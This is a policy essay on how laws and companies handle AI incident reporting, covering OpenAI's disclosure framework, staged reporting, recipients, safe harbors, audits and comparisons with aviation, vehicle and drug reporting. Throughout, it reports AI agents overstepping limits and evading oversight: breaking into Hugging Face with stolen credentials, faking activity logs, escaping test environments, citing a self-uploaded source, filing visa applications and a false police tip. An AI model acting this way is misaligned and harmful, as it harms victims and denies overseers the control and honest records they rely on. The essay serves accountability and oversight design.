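OpenAI published its own disclosure rules on 16 September 2026, after it was criticized for not disclosing an incident. That spring, its agents had posted on outside websites, including DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the activity. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had reported similar behavior before.

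OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, whether or not it breaches anyone's security. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

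| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, or may require notice to third parties | None |

OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face breach on the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company's most serious known incident would therefore have had no deadline. Complicated cases take longer to understand, which is a reason not to set one, but outsiders may need to protect themselves before the investigation ends. The EU Code, by contrast, sets one of its shortest deadlines for cyberattacks.

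The framework is also better than state law in other ways. It covers minor misbehavior and models still in training, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI intends to disclose some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them. The company has also said it is working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the federal government.

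OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. In one case, from October 2025, a model under test could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited that. The public learned of this 11 months later. OpenAI warned that the six reports do not cover every known case or show how often models misbehave. Because the company chooses which cases to publish and can change the framework at any time, outsiders cannot use the reports to count incidents or compare OpenAI with its rivals.

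### Reporting in stages

A law can mostly avoid the conflict between speed and detail by requiring several reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where faster reporting would get in the way of stopping the harm, followed by a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or when officials request one. They think only a few severe incidents need an immediate response from the authorities, and that even the Hugging Face breach might have allowed a slower timetable.

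Several existing rules provide for reporting in stages. The EU Code requires an initial report by the deadlines above, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. CIRCIA requires companies to send substantial new information promptly, and the SEC requires them to amend a filing when they learn facts that were not known when they filed it. California's law is the weakest on updates because a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, even if it finds out that its first report was wrong.

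A staged reporting duty for frontier AI could work as follows. The periods are illustrative, and only incidents that need a full report would go beyond the first stage.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 72 hours after the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable event; 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger | Dates of the event and of discovery; model and version; what the model did; who is affected; whether it is continuing; a person to contact |
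| Update | 15 days after the notice, then every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Corrections; steps taken to stop the harm; likely cause; similar earlier events; whom the developer has told |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution, and no later than six months after the notice | Root cause; full timeline; the model's instructions, tools and safeguards; how it differed from public models; changes made; conditions for resuming the test; remaining questions |

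The notice contains only facts that a developer can get from its logs within a day or two, and "not yet known" should be an acceptable entry for any of them. An engineer could write it in an hour without taking many people away from the emergency. Questions about intent, difficulty and cause belong in the final report, because a developer that has to answer them in three days will guess.

The six-month limit is needed because a deadline that depends on resolution gives a developer a reason to keep the incident open. An agency could extend the limit for an investigation that needs longer. Correcting earlier statements should be compulsory, unlike in California. The law should not punish an honest mistake in a notice, or companies will go back to waiting until they are certain before reporting.

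Developers also have to keep the evidence from the first day. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents, which Hoefer summarizes, tells organizations to preserve records, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, and strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. A mandatory law could adopt the first two. If a company routinely deletes its transcripts after 30 days, its final report will have gaps regardless of the deadline, and with a detection delay of 72 days, as in Philadelphia, the company would never find the incident.

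## Choosing who receives reports and protecting those who make them

California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency-management agencies, and New York will send them to a new office inside its financial regulator. A recipient can use a report well only if its staff understand the report, the law lets the recipient act on the problem, and it may share the report with others who can help. The choice of recipient also affects what developers write, because a company will word its reports more carefully if the recipient can fine it.

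### The possible recipients

| Recipient | Staff to read a report | Power to act | Right to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergency planners and a state cybersecurity center | Cannot order a fix; the attorney general sues | Clear for incident reports, unclear for internal-use summaries |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Still to be hired | Can write rules; the attorney general sues | Limited by the act's confidentiality rules |
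| EU AI Office | Specialists in general-purpose models | Can test models and order changes | Can share abroad under confidentiality agreements |
| Federal AI center | Model testers, on a small budget | None of its own | Depends on its agreements with developers |
| Neutral third party | Can hire specialists | None | Whatever the law or a contract allows |
| The public | Many experts, none obliged to read | Indirect, through lawsuits, purchases and votes | Unlimited |

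California's Office of Emergency Services normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cybersecurity center, so some of its staff understand computer break-ins, but a report about a model that hides its reasoning requires different knowledge. SB 53 lets the office share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but this permission does not mention the summaries of internal-use assessments. If a summary revealed that a model had begun concealing its actions from its developer, without causing a critical safety incident, the official who read it might have no clear authority to tell anyone in the federal government.

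Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security. They cite Illinois as a state where the agency could be unable to share a useful report. A legislature can fix this by adding a sentence that lets the agency share summaries with named federal bodies, provided those bodies keep them confidential.

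New York's office is part of a more suitable agency, the Department of Financial Services, which has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents since 2017 and pays for much of its supervision by charging the companies it supervises. The new office can also write rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail without new legislation. But it is too early to tell whether it will attract people who understand how developers train models.

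The EU AI Office has the most power. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Article 78(5) allows European authorities to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision. However, the office can only share the reports it receives. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European reporting duty has important limitations too, and cites the breach of the Australian health portal as an example of the risk of underreporting.

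The obvious technical recipient at the federal level is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, but it is struggling. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

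Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A drafter who wants the center to receive reports could protect it with a fixed term for its director, its own budget line, and a duty to publish its findings on a schedule. The center would still need another agency to act on its findings, because it cannot order developers to do anything.

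A neutral third party could be a university, a nonprofit or a government agency with no enforcement role. Volunteers already run public databases of AI incidents, but these rely on press coverage and what outsiders submit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that they lack industry support and often the information needed to prevent a recurrence. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants the government to run a national database instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A court can also order a private recipient to hand over a report unless a statute protects the report.

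Publishing reports reaches the most readers and requires no agency. But it also helps attackers if a report explains how an AI agent got past a safeguard that other companies use. Arnold and Llerena would let the government share such details with vulnerable companies and publish the rest where it can.

### Learning from incidents and punishing them

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies reporting systems along seven dimensions. The last column of this table applies them to SB 53's incident reports.

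| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public submit; a state agency receives |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety, and theft of weights that leads to injury |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm | Mostly harm |
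| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing; publication; audit; regulatory action | Limited sharing; aggregated publication |

The first dimension causes the most trouble. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one meant for accountability has to penalize some of those who do. The paper finds that few systems have both goals, and suggests that a government that wants both may need two systems. SB 53 uses one filing for both goals. Making the report mandatory only partly solves the problem, because the developer still decides how much to include in its "short and plain" description.

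Experience in the nine industries also suggests collecting reports from several groups of people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs, including separate ones for pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed.

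Few companies develop frontier AI, but people outside them often see different parts of the same incident. A cloud provider may notice strange traffic before the developer does, and a hacked company knows what the AI agents took. A recipient that accepts reports from all of them can compare the accounts and notice what the developer left out.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

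The FAA responded in 1975 with a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew about aviation and had no power over pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

A report passes through several steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an event on a form. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
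2. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may call the reporter to ask for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and mails it back. It keeps no copy of the name.
5. Analysts remove other identifying details, such as the airline and the exact date, and add the report to a database that anyone can search.

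Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, to punish the reporter. If the FAA learns of the same event in another way, such as from radar records, it can still use that evidence to prove the violation. It will waive the fine or license suspension if the pilot produces the stamped strip and meets certain conditions, but the finding that the pilot broke a rule stays on record.

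The FAA sets four conditions for the waiver. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The program does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA with the reporter's name attached, and it sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. The promise of confidentiality therefore covers near misses and minor violations, while a separate, mandatory system deals with crashes.

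NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that aviation workers trust the arrangement. But the number of reports does not measure how often incidents occur, because people choose whether to file and may do so partly to obtain the waiver. The long decline in American airline accidents also does not prove that the system made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

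### What carries over to AI developers

The separation between the body that reads reports and the body that enforces the law carries over most easily. A legislature could have a technical body receive reports of near misses and bar it from passing them to the attorney general, while incidents that harm outsiders would go to a regulator as usual.

Removing identities from reports would protect AI developers much less than it protects airline pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. A report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify its developer to anyone in the industry. If analysts removed enough detail to prevent this, other developers could learn little from what was left. A legal limit on how officials may use a report is probably worth more to companies than anonymity.

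The waiver would also need changes, because it was designed for individuals.

| Condition in aviation | Possible version for a developer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | The developer did not intend the event and had followed its own framework | Developers deliberately switch off safeguards for some tests |
| No accident or crime | Nobody was hurt, and no model entered an outsider's systems | The waiver would not cover the incidents that companies most fear reporting |
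| Report within ten days | Report within ten days of when the developer knew or should have known | Courts would have to decide what a developer should have known |
| No violation found in five years | No similar violation found in the past year | A company running millions of agents may break rules more often than a pilot |

OpenAI would not have qualified for protection after the Hugging Face breach, because its agents entered another company's servers, and that exclusion seems right. But if a monitor had stopped the agents before they left the test environment, OpenAI could have reported the near miss and received protection, and other developers could have checked their own test environments before anyone was harmed.

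### A frank report as evidence

Suppose a developer writes in an incident report that an engineer had warned two months earlier that the test environment could reach the internet. Other developers would learn more from this sentence than from anything else in the report, but a victim's lawyer would also read it to the jury first. American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. To avoid discouraging repairs, they usually do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend this protection to a report of what went wrong.

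Companies respond to legal risk by writing less. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on its data breach, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was protected legal work. The ruling gave other companies a reason to ask for shorter reports or none. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, notes that many technology companies collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents or harms. It suggests that product liability may make companies even less willing to collect incidents.

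A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose a break-in by an agent would cost its developer a $1 million penalty and $50 million in damages if the victims learned of it. If the developer stays silent, it expects a 20 percent chance of being discovered, in which case it would owe another $1 million for failing to report.

expected cost of silence = 0.2 × ($1 million + $1 million + $50 million) = $10.4 million

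In a hypothetical case, a report that reaches the victims costs the developer $51 million. If the regulator waives the first penalty, the cost falls only to $50 million. Even with the waiver, reporting would be cheaper than silence only if the fine for silence exceeded $199 million. The example leaves out the company's reputation and conscience, but it shows why reduced penalties can fail when most of the cost comes from private lawsuits.

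### What protection costs victims and the public

Legislators can make reporting safer for companies in several ways, and someone else usually bears the cost.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law, which protects trade secrets and keeps details of weak safeguards away from attackers. The exemption gives developers little protection in court, because plaintiffs can still ask the developer for its own copy. It mainly hurts journalists, researchers and people who do not yet know that a model has harmed them, since they cannot ask for a document they have no reason to think exists.

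**Limits on use in court.** CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure, bars courts from admitting the reports it requires, along with documents written solely to prepare them. A plaintiff can still get at the underlying facts by demanding the company's logs and questioning its engineers. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits over damages, but lets lawyers use its factual findings. These limits remove much of a company's reason to fear writing frankly. But victims must then reconstruct at their own expense what the company has already explained to the government, which a small business suing a frontier developer may not be able to afford.

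Reducing penalties for prompt reporting doesn't directly harm victims, because they can still sue, but it does weaken deterrence to some extent. If every report brings a full waiver, a careless company can repeat the same mistake and avoid penalties by reporting it each time. The aviation program prevents this by denying the waiver to repeat offenders. A legislature could also make the waiver depend on the company fixing the problem.

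California's annual report gives anonymized totals, but the industry has only five or six large developers, so a total of one theft of model weights may be enough to identify the company. Officials can prevent this by merging categories, but then readers learn only that some incidents occurred. Customers cannot compare companies in either case.

None of these protections should delay a warning to the people affected. Hugging Face had to identify its attacker by itself, and the Australian government waited at least ten days for a warning after OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal. A statute can apply all of these protections to the regulator's copy of a report and still require the developer to notify anyone whose systems its model has entered, including in the notice which model did it and what it took.

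GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. It would pair them with independent investigations of serious enough incidents and near misses, and with follow-up to ensure that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. These conditions give the public something in return for its lost access. The pilot should last for a fixed period and state its measure of success in advance. For example, officials could compare the detail in reports before and after, and count how many led another developer to change a safeguard. More reports alone would be weak evidence of success, since companies might file trivial ones to gain immunity.

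### The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Geller (2026) pointed out the next day, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that the task force did not include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The omission was strange because Congress chose CISA to receive cyber incident reports under CIRCIA.

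The force's statement of 9 October demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force's leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated". But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that nobody had explained how the government would check compliance. A statement from an interagency group does not create a legal duty by itself, but the government can still pressure developers that want federal contracts or fear an investigation under existing law.

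The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has to send the president its recommendations, but accounts differ on the deadline. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which gives 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) seems to count from the announcement, which gives 1 February. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

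Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting process, is supposed to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, he described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Clayton had said in October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, but in mid-November IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had not announced any such requirement.

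The advantage of having defense and intelligence officials run the process is that they can handle secrets and respond quickly to a foreign attack. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security favors secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A report that stayed inside the Pentagon would not help the Philadelphia police. Michael's standards should therefore specify who else receives the reports.

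### Liability relief for whom?

The November meeting also produced advice on liability, and news outlets disagree about whom it would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official who said the force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. In this account, the limit was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The official thought agencies' standards for acting after a cyber incident might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

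Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defenses. He quotes the task force referring to organizations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place". CNA similarly says the meeting discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) gives a nearly opposite account, in which the leniency is for AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

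Geller's version is the most convincing because it rests on the force's own words. The difference matters because, if agents break into a hospital, relief for the hospital helps a victim that could not have expected the attack, while relief for the developer would protect the company that let the agents out. Protecting the developer would also be hard to reconcile with Clayton's remark in October that a company is responsible when its product hacks a website. An AI company could qualify under Geller's version too, but only if somebody else's agents had attacked it.

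However it is interpreted, this is advice to agencies about their own enforcement. It does not bind state attorneys general and cannot stop victims from suing. Agencies may also ignore it, although Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson sits on the task force.

An older federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives firmer protection. It shields companies from liability when they monitor their systems for threats and share what they find with one another or the government. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that industry considers the act a pillar of collective defense. As of November, it was due to lapse in early December, so anyone relying on it would need to check whether Congress has renewed it. Faegre Drinker (2026) links its protections to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws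 found with AI that the law firm Wiley describes in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The act would probably cover a developer that shared the technique its agent used to break into a server. It is much less likely to cover an explanation of why the agent did so, because that is not information about a cyber threat in the usual sense.

### What is binding

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| State reporting laws and the EU AI Act | Binding on the developers they cover, from their effective dates |
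| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| The force's demand for immediate disclosure | No penalty or legal basis announced |
| Michael's reporting standards | Unfinished |
| The force's advice on liability | Guidance to agencies; no effect on private lawsuits |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Binding protection for voluntary sharing, while in force |

In the one-page accord, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December the companies set deadlines for carrying it out, though missing them would not break the law. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they aim to have internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

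A developer that reports an incident to Michael's office must still report it to California if it meets the state's definition, unless the Office of Emergency Services accepts the federal standard as equivalent. Such acceptance could give Michael's standards legal force in California even if Congress never makes them mandatory.

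## Checking that reports are complete and enforcing the duty

If California's Office of Emergency Services receives no incident reports from a developer for a year, the developer's models may have caused no incidents. But the developer may also have failed to notice an incident, decided that the law did not require a report, or kept quiet about it. A state needs information from someone other than the developer to tell these cases apart. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

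### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | Who noticed first | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | The victim's own announcement |
| Posts on the German wiki | Unclear; OpenAI knew about them | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Anthropic | A review that followed the Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Anthropic | A search for material to give METR |
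| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI's notice to the Australian government |
| Philadelphia police tip | Anthropic | A wider review of old transcripts |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | The same wider review |

The table covers nine incidents if each of Anthropic's break-ins is counted separately. An outsider clearly noticed only one of them before the developer did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stressed that incident when he sued OpenAI in November, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. Outsiders also told the public about the wiki posts, so they revealed two of the nine incidents.

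These figures include only incidents that someone noticed, so they can't show whether developers catch most of their own. Usually only the developer has the transcripts needed to find the rest. Anthropic found all six of its incidents after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and without that prompt it might have found them much later or never.

The table also leaves out most of the cases OpenAI knows about. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is OpenAI's own count of such cases and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

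### Keeping records and tracing agents

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact trade secrets or security details from the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require them to keep logs of what their agents did. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general therefore wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, directing the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). GovAI recommends that the law itself specify which data developers must preserve.

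The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 could serve as a first draft of such a rule. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers should preserve model weights, copies saved during training, test environments, network logs, and actions the controls rejected. Investigators need the rejected actions to find near misses, because they show what an agent tried to do. The agencies also say that agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so investigators should compare a developer's logs with records the agents could not have altered, such as a cloud provider's.

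Searching old logs costs far more than storing them. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was examining about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of training and evaluation data, using some 7,000 processors at a cost of over $500,000 a day. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the same data would cost around $1 million a month, or about as much as two days of the search. A law can therefore require long retention of all data but require a full search only when there is some reason to suspect an incident.

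Logs are of little use to a victim who doesn't know whose agent attacked. Hugging Face could tell that its attacker was an autonomous agent, but OpenAI took another five days to say that the agents were its own. GovAI wants more reliable attribution. A developer can make its agents easier to identify by sending their traffic through registered network addresses or attaching a signed identifier to each request. But an escaped agent is unlikely to use either, and OpenAI's agents broke in with stolen credentials, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

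A regulator could instead send the times and technical traces of an attack to every frontier developer and require each to search its logs and answer within, for example, 48 hours. This is practical because there are so few frontier developers. These searches would not identify an agent that somebody built on a freely downloadable model and ran on their own machines.

### Audits and independent investigations

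Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits from January 2028. If an auditor only compares a developer's conduct with its framework, the audit may miss an incident that the developer never recorded as one. To find it, the auditor has to read some logs. With a random sample of test runs, the chance of success is roughly:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of runs sampled)^(runs with an unreported incident)

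Suppose 10 of a developer's 1,000 test runs contain an unreported break-in. An auditor who reads 5 percent of the runs has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, and would need to read about 26 percent for a 95 percent chance. Focusing on runs that may have had internet access would improve the odds. But the auditor can sample only from the runs the developer lists, and Anthropic's first review left out a whole batch.

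Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check, which is difficult in such a small field. Since finishing work on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues), one co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers has joined OpenAI. Demand for people with this expertise will probably grow. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of around 30 models above California's compute threshold by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. An audit law should at least set a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a company it has audited.

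An incident investigation can go deeper than a routine audit, provided the investigators choose the questions. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach on terms set by OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigators could therefore explain much about the agents but little about OpenAI's own mistakes.

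The EU does not require the independent investigations that GovAI recommends. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to conduct them. The agency would need the power to demand documents. Arnold and Llerena observe that officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event, so no reporting form can ask for everything in advance.

### Reports from victims, the public and employees

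SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. This is a weakness, because a victim may know about an attack before the developer does. The law could at least require the office to check whether each public report matches one from a developer.

Outsiders will rarely see an incident that stays inside a developer's own computers. For such incidents, the state depends on employees.

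SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover attorney's fees.

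The protection has two gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who notices strange traffic may fall outside it. It also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports, is not one of these recipients.

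The narrow definition of an incident weakens the whistleblower protection further. Anthropic's visa applications probably did not meet that definition, so not reporting them would not have broken the reporting rule. To be protected, an employee who revealed them would have had to show a catastrophic danger or rely on California's older whistleblower law, which generally requires a suspected violation of some other rule. Including control incidents in the definition would therefore protect more employees, even if the whistleblower section stayed the same.

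### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required similar reports since June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was active within 30 seconds of impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes.

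NHTSA's first published data covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from their customers. The count therefore does not show that Tesla's cars were more dangerous than others. A manufacturer and an operator could also report the same crash, and a company could file several versions of one report, so a reader has to merge duplicates before counting crashes.

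Even Tesla's crash data had large gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it explained that the company mostly learned of crashes that set off an airbag or tightened a seat belt. Only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing many reports months late. The company blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection.

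The order's best-known penalty was for an incomplete report. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports left out the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Cruise suffered far more from losing its driverless permits, which California's motor vehicle department suspended three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Under SB 53, officials have no comparable permit to suspend.

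NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if damage exceeds $1,000. The changes reduce paperwork, but crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. An AI regulator that revises its definition of an incident should expect the same problem.

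NHTSA could find many of these gaps because it also had police reports, drivers' complaints and news coverage. If an AI agent switches off a monitor inside a company's data center, there will be no police report to check the company's disclosures against.

### Missing reports on drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices. Researchers have measured how many reports are missing by searching for the events independently, for example in patients' records:

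under-reporting = 1 − (events reported ÷ events found by an independent search)

Hazell and Shakir (2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. Most of the studies concerned voluntary reports by doctors, often outside the United States, so the figure does not show how often companies ignore a legal duty. For medical devices, the Government Accountability Office concluded in 1986 that less than 1 percent of problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. It also found that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious problems.

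Medical device manufacturers must by law tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked over 4 million of these reports. About 71 percent arrived on time, and about 9 percent came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Another 15 percent or so had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

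A legal duty on companies probably produces much better reporting than a voluntary system. But a study of the reports the FDA received can count late reports, not those that manufacturers never sent. To find unreported incidents, an AI regulator would have to do a similar independent search, using a random sample of developers' logs as the closest equivalent to a patient's records.

### What a violation costs

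| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Equivalent for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 26 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 26 or 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $600 million, or 11 days |

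SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a statement the act forbids. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents.

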